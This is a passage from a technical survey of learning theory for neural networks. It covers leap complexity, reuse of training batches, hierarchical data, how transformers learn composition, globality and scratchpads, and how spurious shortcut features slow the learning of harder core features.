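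On each plateau, the network has already fitted the terms whose inputs it has learned to use. The gradient is close to zero, although the loss could still go much lower. Such a point is a saddle, and the whole pattern is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. As in the parity experiments, the weights on the next group of inputs grow during the plateau, until the loss suddenly drops to the next plateau.

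A rough calculation gives the length of a plateau. Suppose the next leap has D new inputs, with D above 2, and their weights all start at about 1/√d. As in the simplified PolyNet, the weights speed up one another's growth, so their common value v grows at the rate v^(D−1). Growth becomes rapid once the step size times the number of steps T reaches about d^(D/2−1). Each step uses a single random example, and the errors add up to about the step size times √T. This total must stay below 1/√d, or the noise will overwhelm the starting weights. Dividing the first condition by the second gives √T of at least d^((D−1)/2), so T is about d^(D−1). For leaps of 4 and 5, this gives the d³ and d⁴ in the table.

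With a constant step size, the theorem gives the right total time but overestimates how long the shorter plateaus last in the experiment. The paper proves the shorter times only for the case where the step size changes during training and each leap is larger than the one before.

### Adding an intermediate term

The same arithmetic shows how much an intermediate result is worth. A product of 2k inputs has leap 2k. If the target also includes the product of the first k, the leap falls to k, because the network can find the first half, use it, and then look for the second half. For k = 3 and d = 100, leaving out constants and logarithms:

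| target | leap | examples | k = 3, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁⋯z₂ₖ | 2k | d^(2k−1) | 10 billion |
| z₁⋯zₖ + z₁⋯z₂ₖ | k | d^(k−1) | 10,000 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + … + z₁⋯z₂ₖ | 1 | d | 100 |

One extra term reduces the number of examples by a factor of d^k, which is a million here. The final product still has six inputs in all three rows.

Kernel methods don't benefit from the extra terms and need at least on the order of d^(2k) examples for all three targets. They fix their features in advance and learn only how to weight them. The saving therefore depends on the network changing its hidden units as it learns, and on the training signal containing the intermediate term. Someone who has only the final answers can't simply add that term.

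### Using the same examples twice

All of these training requirements assume that SGD uses each example only once. Reusing a batch lets SGD go beyond correlational queries, and some functions with large leaps then take little training to learn.

*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) studies normally distributed inputs. One of its targets is y = z³ − 3z, where z is the component of the input along a hidden direction. For such inputs the leap counts repeated factors, so this target has leap 3. The label is uncorrelated with z, since E[yz] = E[z⁴] − 3E[z²] = 3 − 3 = 0, but the cube of the label is correlated with z, since E[y³z] = 324.

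A second step on the same batch gives gradient descent access to higher powers of the label. The first step adds a small multiple of every example, scaled by its label, to the unit's weights. Each example overlaps strongly with itself and only weakly and randomly with the others, so the unit's response to it on the second step depends on its label. The gradient multiplies the label by a function of this response, which produces the higher powers. In a simulation with d = 5,000 and 15,000 examples, two steps on the same batch produced a clear correlation with the hidden direction, while steps on fresh batches learned nothing. One-pass SGD would need about d² examples, or 25 million.

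This result disproved a conjecture in *SGD learning on neural networks* that reuse could lower the number of examples only to about d^(leap/2). But Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025) proved in *From Information to Generative Exponent* that if the first of the two steps is too small, the powers of the label have too little effect, and the number of examples needed rises back to the one-pass figure. With the right settings, about d examples (up to logarithmic factors) are enough for any polynomial of one hidden direction.

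The two-step trick fails for some targets because of their symmetry. If y = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, then z and −z give the same label, so no function of the label can correlate with z. Dandi and colleagues proved that in such cases, with batches of order d, the number of steps needed to find the direction must grow with d. Tsiolis and colleagues showed that about d examples are still enough. The product z₁z₂z₃ has a similar problem, since flipping the signs of two inputs leaves it unchanged.

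Parity stays hard because its labels are always ±1, so y² = 1 and y³ = y, and powers of the label add nothing new. Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries* that for ±1 labels the leap is the same whether or not a learner may transform the label. For numerical labels the leap can differ greatly. One of their targets with P relevant inputs has leap P − 1 without transformations and leap 1 with them. They also found that training on the absolute error instead of the squared error brings the same benefit without reusing training examples, because its gradient depends on the sign of the error, which is not a linear function of the label.

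*The Generative Leap* (2025) defines a leap that allows any transformation of the label at every stage, and proves that this leap is never larger than the original leap. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) finds that reusing samples helps even on a target where transforming the label doesn't, although the advantage there is only a factor of log d.

It is unclear how much of this applies to real training runs. Dandi and colleagues suggest that real datasets contain so many similar examples that even a single pass works like reusing examples, but this is a heuristic argument, not part of their theorem. For a chain that ends in a yes-or-no answer, the ±1 result is the relevant one, so transforming the label can't replace missing partial credit.

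### The Random Hierarchy Model

Partial credit in staircase functions comes from terms that someone wrote into the target, but in layered data it can arise without being built in. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) studies this with a family of artificial tasks called the Random Hierarchy Model. Each class expands into a string of s high-level symbols, much as a portrait consists of a face, a body and a background. Each of those symbols expands into s lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels, giving an input of length d = s^L. The expansion rules are random, except that every symbol has m alternative expansions, or "synonyms", and no string can come from two different symbols. The network is trained only on the lowest-level string and the class, so it has to learn all the levels in between.

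Deep networks needed about n_c m^L examples, where n_c is the number of classes. With s = 2, three levels, and eight each of classes, symbols and synonyms, the inputs have length 8, and the networks need about 8⁴ = 4,096 examples out of about 16.8 million possible ones. In terms of the input length d, m^L is d^(ln m/ln s), which is d³ in this case. In tests on smaller versions of the task, two-layer networks needed a fixed share of all possible inputs, a number that grows exponentially with d.

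Deep networks succeed because random rules make the bottom symbols correlate with the class. Since each symbol has only a few expansions, a given pair of bottom symbols at a given position will be somewhat more common in some classes than in others. Synonymous pairs have exactly the same class frequencies, so a learner can group them by counting and replace each pair with its group's symbol. This leaves the same problem with half the input length and one fewer level.

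The counts also explain how many examples are needed. In the case above, a pair's frequency in a given class typically differs from the average by about a third. This difference is the signal. Of P training examples, about P/512 belong to that class and have that pair at that position, so the relative sampling error is about 1/√(P/512). The error falls to the size of the signal at P = 4,096. In general, the two are equal at P = n_c m^L, which matches the number Cagnetta and colleagues measured in training. The hidden layers also stopped distinguishing between synonyms at about this number of examples. All levels became learnable together, so the weak correlations at the lowest level determined how many examples were needed.

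Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) turned this explanation into a theorem in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. They train a deep convolutional network one layer at a time from the bottom up, and each layer learns to predict the class from a single patch of its input. Synonyms then get nearly the same prediction, so the next layer can use that prediction as the parent symbol. Training again takes about m^L examples. The proof assumes that the class correlates with the lower-level parts, that the network's structure matches the hierarchy, and that s is known in advance. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves that residual networks trained with layerwise SGD can learn another family of layered targets, assuming the labels are detailed and varied.

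Cagnetta and colleagues also removed the correlations by choosing rules that made every string, at every level and position, equally common in every class. Parity is a special case of this version, with two classes, two symbols and two synonyms. Deep convolutional networks matched to the hierarchy performed close to chance, especially with more than two symbols, even when trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs.

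This is the most direct evidence on what makes a chain hard to learn. Both versions have the same number of levels and allow the same computation, but deep networks learn only the one whose lower levels correlate with the class. The difficulty therefore comes from the lack of these correlations, not from the number of steps as such. Extra levels do make a chain harder to learn, but they do so because each one weakens the correlations at the bottom by a factor of √m, which multiplies the number of examples needed by m.

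How much partial credit real data contain has to be measured. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues assume three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, and estimate that learning takes between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples. Modern networks need a similar number, but the range is wide and nobody measured the levels or the synonyms. Cagnetta reports in a later talk, *Towards a theory of deep learning for hierarchical and compositional data*, that the link between correlations and training set size also holds outside the artificial data.

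A chain's length therefore doesn't imply premise 2 of the shortcut argument, that the core feature gets a much weaker push early on. By the leap formula, a ten-step staircase takes about d examples, while a bare product of three inputs takes about d².

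## Composing functions: what transformers can compute and what they can learn

Parity is an imperfect model of a reasoning chain because it needs few operations in sequence. Function composition, as in the Tesla question, is a closer model, and it can require any number of lookups. Theorists now know fairly well how many layers a transformer needs to compute such a chain, and they have partial answers on when gradient descent learns it.

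### One lookup per layer

A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each token of its input, where a token is a word, a symbol or a piece of a word. In an attention layer, every position copies information from other positions. The layer computes a score for each pair of positions, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 (an operation called softmax), and adds a weighted average of the vectors to each position's own vector. If the columns of a matrix X are the vectors, then

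new X = X + W_OV · X · softmax(Xᵀ · W_KQ · X)

The matrix W_KQ determines where each position reads from, and W_OV determines what it copies. When one attention score is far above the rest, the position copies from a single other position, like looking up an entry in a table. All positions do this at once, but none can use another's result until the next layer. A chain of k lookups would therefore seem to need k layers.

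### The k-fold composition task

Suppose a prompt states that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, then asks what day John plays. The prompt supplies the first and last links of the chain, but the model must already know that a quarterback plays football. Wang, Nichani and colleagues use this example in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* to motivate a task that alternates between hidden links and links in the input.

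The task has N items and k rounds. Round i applies a hidden permutation πᵢ and then an input permutation σᵢ, where a permutation is a table that sends each of the N items to a different one. The hidden tables are the same for every example, while the input tables are random and new each time. The target is

f(σ, x) = σₖ(πₖ( … σ₁(π₁(x)) … ))

With N = 3 and k = 2, one example might look like this:

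| table | sends 1 to | sends 2 to | sends 3 to | in the input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ | 2 | 3 | 1 | no |
| σ₁ | 3 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| π₂ | 1 | 3 | 2 | no |
| σ₂ | 2 | 1 | 3 | yes |

Starting from x = 3, the chain runs 3 → 1 → 3 → 2 → 1, so the label is 1. The learner is given σ₁, σ₂, the starting item and the label, but none of the values in between. It has to infer the hidden tables from many such examples. This example has only 36 possible pairs of hidden tables, but for N = 5 and k = 16 there are about 10³³ possible sets of hidden tables.

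### Doubling the number of rounds

A transformer needs only log₂k + 1 layers for this task when k is a power of two. The input contains one token for each entry of each input table, so position (i, j) holds the value σᵢ(j). In the example, the two layers work as follows:

- In layer 1, position (1, 3) reads from position (1, 1), because π₁ sends 3 to 1, and copies σ₁(1) = 3. At the same time, position (2, 3) reads from position (2, 2), because π₂ sends 3 to 2, and copies σ₂(2) = 1. Every position now holds the result of one full round.
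- In layer 2, position (1, 3) has the result 3, so it reads from position (2, 3) and copies the 1 stored there. That is the answer after two rounds.

With more rounds, a third layer would join pairs of two-round results into four-round results, and so on. Sixteen rounds contain 32 lookups but take five layers, and 1,024 rounds take eleven. But this requires a lot of parallel work, since every position computes its stretch of the chain whether or not the answer depends on it.

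Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, had used this trick for a related task in which all the links are in the input. Their transformer follows k links with ⌊log₂k⌋ + 2 layers. They also showed that, if an unproven conjecture about parallel computation is true, the depth must grow at least in proportion to log k unless the layers get wider almost in proportion to k.

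The number of operations in sequence is therefore a poor guide to whether a transformer can represent a chain.

### Training only on full-length chains

Wang and colleagues proved that the task is very hard for an SQ learner (one that sees only approximate averages over the data) if every example has all k rounds. The reason is similar to the near misses in parity. Suppose a learner guesses all the hidden tables, and its guess for πᵢ agrees with the true table on aᵢ of the N items. The chance that the guess predicts the label correctly is then

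1/N + (N − 1)/N × (a₁ − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (aₖ − 1)/(N − 1)

A perfect table has aᵢ = N and contributes a factor of 1. A table that is correct on exactly one item contributes a factor of 0, so the whole guess is no better than chance even if all the other tables are perfect. Two random permutations agree on one item on average, so a typical wrong table is correct on about one item. Partly correct tables don't help much. With N = 10 and half of every table correct, accuracy is 13.5% for k = 4 and 10.1% for k = 8, compared with 10% for random guessing.

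By the theorem, any SQ learner needs at least N^Ω(k) queries or a tolerance of at most N^−Ω(k) to bring its error below a certain constant, where Ω(k) means at least some fixed multiple of k. This holds for every architecture, including transformers with enough layers to represent the answer. A tolerance of τ corresponds to about 1/τ² examples, as before, so the proof implies that the learner needs about N^(k/2) examples, ignoring logarithms, or exponentially many queries. In principle, about kN log N examples, or roughly 130 for N = 5 and k = 16, contain enough information to identify the hidden tables.

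As with parity, the step from SQ learners to gradient descent is only heuristic. The theorem also assumes that the input tables are uniformly random. If some entries were more likely than others, a partly correct guess could do better than chance.

### Adding shorter chains

Wang and colleagues proved that gradient descent learns the full task if the training data also include shorter chains, presented in order of difficulty. This curriculum has log₂k + 1 stages. The labels are one-round answers in the first stage, two-round answers in the second, then four-round answers, and so on up to k. The examples can start at any round, and the chain wraps around from round k to round 1. About k⁴N⁶ examples per stage are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

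The first stage works because one-round labels reveal the entries of the hidden tables. For a question about round i and item j, the label is σᵢ(πᵢ(j)), where πᵢ is the hidden table. This value is always at entry πᵢ(j) of input table σᵢ, but it can be anywhere in the other input tables. Averaged over examples, the gradient therefore raises the score for reading from entry πᵢ(j), while the contributions from the other tables cancel. This part of the gradient is proportional to 1/(k²N²), which is small but shrinks only as a power of k, and a single large gradient step is enough to write all the hidden tables into the first layer. In the second stage, the second layer can build on the one-round results, and later layers continue in the same way.

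A second theorem shows that training also succeeds on an unordered mixture of all these lengths, with about as many examples. Until a layer has learned where to read, it attends equally to all positions and passes on no useful signal, so the gradient for the layer above it is zero in the idealised calculation. The layers therefore learn one after another, as they would under the curriculum.

These guarantees describe how the resources needed for learning grow, and those resources are large even for small cases. Ignoring constants and logarithms, k⁴N⁶ is about a billion for N = 5 and k = 16, while N^(k/2) is only about 400,000. At k = 64 with the same N, they are about 3 × 10¹¹ and 2 × 10²².

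The theorems also apply to a simplified transformer, with only attention layers and a separate output layer for each chain length, and they assume that k is a power of two. The matrices W_OV are fixed in advance to the pattern that the doubling construction needs. This pattern contains no information about the hidden tables, but fixing it removes part of the learning problem, since the average gradient on these matrices is zero if they start at zero. A small experiment suggests that the result carries over to more ordinary models. A standard transformer learned the four-round task from 100,000 examples with one, two or four rounds, but failed when trained on four-round examples alone.

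The shorter chains give each layer its own training signal, as the extra terms in a staircase function do.

### Globality degree

Leap complexity applies to independent inputs, which rules out most questions about facts or graphs. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a measure for arbitrary sequences of tokens. The globality degree of a task is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with the counts of every token in the input, carry usable information about the label. In symbols, it is the size of the smallest set of positions S for which

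I(X[S], counts; Y) ≥ n^(−O(1))

Here I is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the label Y from knowing the tokens and counts. The right-hand side means that this information may shrink as the input length n grows, but no faster than some fixed inverse power of n.

The definition of globality includes token counts because transformers can use them easily. Without positional information, a transformer's output depends only on which tokens occur and how often. The product of all n inputs is therefore easy under this measure, since the number of −1s determines it. The product of k of the n inputs has globality k if k is at most n/2.

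Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance on a task if and only if the task's globality stays constant as the input grows. The conjecture covers only this initial progress, which theorists call weak learning. In the three-bit example, the shortcut x₃ alone gives the task a globality of 1, however many inputs the core feature multiplies together. Low globality therefore indicates that a network can learn something useful from a few tokens, but what it learns may be a shortcut.

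### The cycle task

Abbe and colleagues build a task without such cues from graphs made of cycles. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by edges, which here are arrows. In half the examples, the graph is two separate cycles of n vertices each, with one queried vertex in each cycle. In the other half, it is one cycle of 2n vertices, with the two queried vertices n steps apart. The input lists the edges and the two queried vertices, and the label is whether a path joins them.

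Every vertex has one arrow in and one arrow out, so counting edges doesn't distinguish the two classes. Neither does examining any n − 1 edges, because they are too few to close a cycle of length n, and every set of fragments they can form is equally likely in both classes. For n = 3, leaving the query aside, the two edges a → b and c → d both occur in 5% of the two-cycle graphs (2 of 40) and in 5% of the one-cycle graphs (6 of 120). The same percentages hold for a → b and b → c. Adding a third edge, c → a, would show that the graph has two cycles, since those three edges never occur together in a single cycle of six.

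The globality is therefore at least n. Even n edges are almost always uninformative, because they help only if they form a whole cycle. In a two-cycle graph with n = 12, a random choice of 12 edges does so less than once in a million tries.

Abbe and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers of about 10, 25 and 85 million parameters from scratch, with 512 new graphs at every step. The number of steps needed to reach 95% accuracy grew roughly exponentially with n at all three sizes. For n = 7 (graphs with only 14 edges), the smallest model had not learned the task after 100,000 steps, or about 51 million graphs. Depth alone doesn't explain the steep growth, because transformers can represent graph connectivity if their number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length.

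They proved the negative half of their conjecture for one variant of this task. The graph is either one cycle of 3n vertices or three cycles of n vertices, and the vertex names divide it into n blocks of three edges each. Each block is then a permutation of three items, and the label depends on whether composing all n permutations returns every item to where it started. A transformer with random initial weights and random position codes is not biased toward any order of the blocks, so learning the composition in the right order is as hard as learning it in a scrambled order. Compositions in different orders are nearly uncorrelated, so the difference between the gradient and the one random labels would give shrinks exponentially in n.

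The theorem assumes gradients averaged over all possible inputs, or over very large batches, with limited precision or added noise. It also assumes that every position can read from every other. The theorem does not strictly apply to the experiments, because the GPT-2-style models learn their position codes and have a causal mask, which stops positions from reading later ones. Abbe and colleagues note that a causal mask or well-chosen position codes could make some tasks of higher globality learnable. The general conjecture remains unproven in both directions.

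Easier examples help here as well. When the smallest model trained on an equal mixture of sizes 2 to 7, it learned the sizes in order of difficulty, and its accuracy on size 7 rose above chance within the first 30,000 steps. Raising the size step by step got the model to high accuracy slightly sooner. Dropping the smaller sizes along the way was faster still, but the model then lost the ability to solve them.

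### Random graphs and the degree shortcut

Transformers quickly appear to do much better on random graphs. Abbe and colleagues drew 24 edges at random among 24 vertices. In half the examples, no path joined the two queried vertices, and in the other half, the two were one to four edges apart. Test accuracy passed 80% after about 2,000 training steps.

A very simple rule does equally well, with about 82% accuracy. It answers "not connected" if no arrow leaves the first vertex or no arrow enters the second, and "connected" otherwise, so it uses only the degree (number of edges) of each queried vertex. The model's answers closely matched this rule. The model was right on all connected pairs and about 60% of unconnected ones, and in almost every case where it answered "not connected", one of the two arrows was missing. On graphs made only of cycles, where the rule is useless, the model always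 answered "connected" and scored 50%, even when the queried vertices were at most two steps apart.

These results fit premises 2 and 3 of the shortcut argument. The same architecture learned a cue based on one or two edges in a few thousand steps, but failed to learn the cycle task for n = 7 in 100,000 steps. They do not test premise 4, which would require comparing how fast the model learns to find paths with and without the degree cue in otherwise similar data.

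Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, found a different reason why transformers can learn a degree shortcut. They trained two-layer transformers to mark every connected pair in random graphs with 20 vertices. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs, but when a graph consisted of two separate chains of ten vertices, they almost never got the whole graph right.

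In a simplified transformer with non-negative weights, each layer can triple the distance over which the model traces paths, so L layers can handle distances of at most 3^L. Two layers reach nine steps, just enough for a chain of ten vertices. The models could therefore have represented the right method, but their training data also contained connected pairs more than nine steps apart. On those pairs, the models could lower the loss by guessing from vertex degrees but not by tracing paths.

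Ye and colleagues split the weights of the simplified model into a part that traces paths and a part that uses degrees. Both parts grow early in training. Later, unconnected pairs shrink the degree part, because it wrongly marks them as connected, while connected pairs that are out of reach make it grow. The theorem gives conditions under which the degree part vanishes, assuming that the weights already treat all vertices alike. In experiments, standard two-layer transformers trained only on graphs within reach did learn to handle the two chains. A few out-of-reach pairs did not harm the simplified model. But limiting the training distances to less than the model's reach was too strict. One-layer models with a reach of three steps, trained only on distances up to two, could not extend the method to three.

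A model can also learn a shortcut because it is too shallow to compute the core feature on part of the training data. Depth was probably not the problem in Abbe and colleagues' experiment, where a six-layer model had to find paths of at most four steps.

### Scratchpads

A scratchpad is text that the model writes between the question and the answer. The results depend on whether the training data specify what to write there.

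Abbe and colleagues call a scratchpad agnostic if it has no target text, so the model can write anything in it and the loss depends only on the final answer. They prove that an agnostic scratchpad doesn't help with the three-cycle variant, under nearly the same assumptions as before, and conjecture that it doesn't help with any task whose globality grows with the input. The extra tokens give the model more memory and computation, but they affect the loss only through the final answer, and that training signal is as weak as it was without them.

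An educated scratchpad gives the correct intermediate steps, so the model gets a separate training signal for each. For the product of k inputs, the steps are the running products x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on. Each one depends on two tokens, the previous product and the next input, so the globality falls from k to 2. With these steps, a transformer learned the product of the first 200 of 400 bits. For the cycle task, the steps list the vertices along the path from the first queried vertex, which reduces the globality to 3. The model learned this task easily as n grew.

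Models with an educated scratchpad can still depend on the number of steps they saw in training. In an experiment with 24-vertex graphs, the correct path always had six steps during training and twelve at test time. The model quickly reached perfect accuracy on the training graphs but failed on the test graphs.

Abbe and colleagues fixed this with an "inductive scratchpad". At each step, the model can read only the question and the most recent state, and the position codes restart from the same point. The model learns a single update rule that it can apply any number of times, and it handled the twelve-step paths. For parity, models trained on up to 30 bits worked on 50 to 55. For addition, they generalized from 10 digits to 18, or from 4 to 26 with a less natural input format. The method requires someone to know a suitable update rule and write out the states for training.

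### Models that already have some skills

All the hardness results so far concern training from random initial weights. The proof for the three-cycle variant depends on random initialization because it assumes that the model starts with no preference for any order of the blocks. A pretrained language model has learned from a great deal of text and may be able to do short chains before it is trained on long ones. Abbe and colleagues leave such models to future work.

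In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyse a version of this situation in which a model must apply the same unknown update rule T times to a state, as when keeping a running total that starts again at 0 after 9. The model can initially solve blocks of B steps with some constant probability, where B is much smaller than T. A checker reports whether a final answer is correct.

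Training directly on long chains can fail because the model almost never gets one right. If it solves half of all ten-step blocks and its errors are independent, it completes ten blocks in a row about once in a thousand attempts, so its attempts rarely pass the checker. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that an algorithm can avoid this by training on short blocks first and then joining them into longer ones. The model then needs some initial skill only on blocks of length B, which can be an exponentially weaker requirement than some initial skill on full chains of length T.

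Without a pretrained model, the learner can instead query the correct state at any step. Labelling every intermediate state takes on the order of T labels. By breaking long chains into shorter ones, the learner uses only 2^O(√log T) labels, up to smaller factors in the exponent. This number grows more slowly than any positive power of T.

Both results require each new state to depend only on the previous state and the next input symbol, with no randomness. They therefore don't cover ordinary transformers, which can read the whole history, although a state may represent a whole block of tokens.

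## How a learned shortcut slows the learning of the harder feature

Premise 4 of the shortcut argument was that training pushes a network less strongly toward the core feature once the network uses a shortcut. A short calculation shows why this happens and how strong the effect is.

### The push that remains

With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), an example's pull on the weights depends on its margin m, the label times the network's output:

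pull = 1 / (1 + e^m)

A network that outputs 0 for every input gives each example a margin of 0 and a pull of 0.5. At a margin of 2.2 the pull is 0.1, and at −2.2 it is 0.9. Examples the network already classifies correctly and confidently therefore contribute little to the next gradient step.

In the three-bit example, x₃ agrees with the label on 36 of the 40 examples. Suppose the network has learned only x₃ and outputs w·x₃. The loss is lowest at w = log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, which gives the majority group a margin of 2.2 and the minority group a margin of −2.2. The push toward a core feature that equals the label is the average pull:

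0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

This push was 0.5 before the network learned x₃. The four minority examples now supply as much of what is left as the other 36 together. For x₃, the two terms cancel, so w stops growing.

If the shortcut is wrong on a fraction f of the examples, the remaining push is 2f(1 − f):

| f | best weight on the shortcut | remaining push toward the core feature | share of the original push |
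|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (useless shortcut) | 0 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.375 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.18 | 36% |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.020 | 4% |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.002 | 0.4% |

Qiu and colleagues proved that the same factor, 4f(1 − f), applies to a core feature that the network still has to build from several inputs. Their proof assumes that one part of the network has fitted the shortcut perfectly and that the rest still outputs about zero. For a product of four inputs out of 101, the weak early gradient described in premise 2 would fall from 0.0004 to about 0.00014 at f = 0.1.

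The random error of a batch also shrinks, but only by the square root of the same factor. Detecting the push therefore takes 1/(4f(1 − f)) times as many examples, which is 2.8 times as many for f = 0.1 and 25 times as many for f = 0.01.

The slowdown also occurs with the squared loss. The best fit to the shortcut is then 0.8x₃, which reduces the push toward the core feature from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, the same proportion as with the logistic loss.

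### Gradient starvation

This effect is called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term and illustrated it with pictures of cats and dogs. After the experimenters brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats, the network classified by brightness alone.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give it a formal definition. They study a linearised network, meaning one whose output they approximate as a linear function of its weights. In such a network, a feature is a direction in weight space, and its strength s measures how much a change of the weights in that direction changes the outputs on the training examples. The response z measures how much the trained network uses the feature. Feature i starves feature j if

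dz_j / d(s_i²) < 0

Making feature i stronger makes the network use feature j less. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens to the weaker of two features when the features are coupled, meaning roughly that the same examples contain both. If each example contained only one of them, learning the first feature would not reduce the gradient from the examples that contain the second.

The theorem covers two weakly coupled features and a little weight decay (a penalty on large weights). It describes the network at the end of training, whereas premise 4 concerns the speed of learning. A linearised network also can't form new features as it learns, so the theorem doesn't cover the search for the right inputs, which makes multi-step features hard to learn.

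A small change in the data can stop a network from learning a harder feature. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units on two classes of points in a plane, and it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could separate the classes by a small margin. With the shifted points, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, other standard regularisers, a different optimiser and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

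If large margins cause the starvation, keeping them small should relieve it. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by replacing weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's outputs. In one test, the network had to classify handwritten digits, coloured red or green, as low or high. The colour agreed with the label on 80–90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. The network trained with the penalty had still learned the colour. On coloured images without digits, it did as badly as the ordinary network but was much less confident, so the shape of the digit could outweigh the colour when both were present.

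This supports the proposed mechanism, with two reservations. Random errors in a quarter of the labels made the colour more predictive than the digit during training, so the result doesn't show a network favouring a less predictive feature. The experimenters also used the test data to choose the penalty strength for this method and the competing ones.

### One simple feature against 249 complex ones

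Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, show how much a network can neglect the harder feature. Each input in their data is a list of numbers, and each number is a feature that perfectly predicts the label on its own. One threshold separates the classes on the simple feature, but on a complex feature the classes alternate in five bands, so a classifier needs four thresholds.

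Shah and colleagues trained a network with 2,000 hidden units on one simple feature and 249 complex ones. Shuffling all 249 complex features across the test examples made no difference to how well the network separated the classes, but shuffling the simple feature reduced its performance to chance. When they removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy, which shows that they could learn the complex features.

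The simple feature was never wrong in these data, so f was 0. Its weight could keep growing, which increased the margins and shrank the gradient for learning other features toward zero. Pezeshki and colleagues compare this to learning chess from a book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A reader can get every position in the book right by following the arrows, without learning to play.

In a second experiment, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that it was right only 95% of the time, while the complex features, which had seven bands, were always right. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. A search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay did not change this.

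By the logistic calculation, a shortcut that is wrong 5% of the time leaves 19% of the original push. That should delay the learning of complex features but not prevent it. Memorisation may explain what happened to the remaining push. Training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so the networks had fitted most of the exceptions in some way that didn't carry over to new examples. Once a network has memorised the exceptions, their margins are large too, and they no longer push it toward the core feature. Memorisation can have this effect only when training repeats a fixed set of examples.

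Shah and colleagues also prove a small version of the result, with one simple feature, one three-band feature and many noise inputs. The proof uses the hinge loss, whose gradient with respect to the model's output has constant size for each example until that example's margin reaches 1, and is zero after that.

### XOR with a linear cue

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses the whole process in a network that is not linearised. The task is almost the same as the three-bit example. The label is −x₁x₂ (XOR), x₃ agrees with the label except on a fraction f of the examples, and the other d − 3 inputs are coin flips. SGD trains both layers of a two-layer network with the logistic loss, using a fresh batch at every step. Without the cue x₃, such a network learns XOR from about d examples, up to powers of log d.

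With learning rate η, training goes through three phases:

- **Alignment**, for about √(log d / d)/η steps. Each hidden unit starts with a random weight on x₃ and an output weight of random sign. By the end of this phase the two signs agree in every unit, so every unit moves the prediction in the direction of x₃.
- **Growth**, for about log(log d)/η steps. The weights on x₃ grow exponentially. The weights on XOR can grow at a similar rate, but x₃ has a head start of about √d. When the phase ends, the prediction matches x₃ on nearly every input.
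- **Suppression**, for most of the training. The majority group now has large margins, so the weights on x₃ grow more slowly. The growth of the weights on XOR falls exponentially as the average margin increases.

The shortcut therefore gets ahead of XOR before it slows the learning of XOR. Up to the end of the second phase, XOR lags only because it started behind.

The theorem covers about log(d)/η steps, which would be enough to learn XOR if x₃ were useless. After that many steps, the network is right on almost all of the majority group and wrong on almost all of the minority group. The proof requires f to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority group's share of the data must approach zero as the number of inputs grows.

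Only the suppression phase needs this condition. The weights on x₃ grow in proportion to

1 − f − 1/(1 + e^(−γ))

where γ is the average margin. This is zero at γ = log((1 − f)/f), the same best weight as in the logistic calculation. If f stays fixed while d grows, the margin reaches that value during training and overshoots it. The weights on x₃ then shrink, and the suppression weakens.

For fixed f, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and a calculation for an idealised single unit, but no full theorem. In a simulation with 100 inputs, ten hidden units and f = 0.1, the weights on XOR stayed small throughout the three phases. With a large enough minority group, several units picked up XOR after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. In the idealised calculation, the weight on XOR grows at the rate

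2f(1 − f) × log((1 − f)/f)

The first factor is the remaining push from the logistic calculation. If the weight on XOR starts at 0.01, it overtakes the weight on x₃ after about 13/η steps for f = 0.1, 59/η for f = 0.01 and 400/η for f = 0.001. The rate is above zero whenever f is, so the shortcut delays the learning of XOR for a long time but does not prevent it.

### Shortcuts and core features of different degree

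Qiu and colleagues measured the delay by training two-layer networks with 100 hidden units on fresh examples until the predictions reached a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature. They compared how long this took with how long it took on data in which the shortcut was useless. The core feature and the shortcut were either both parities or both staircase functions rounded to +1 or −1.

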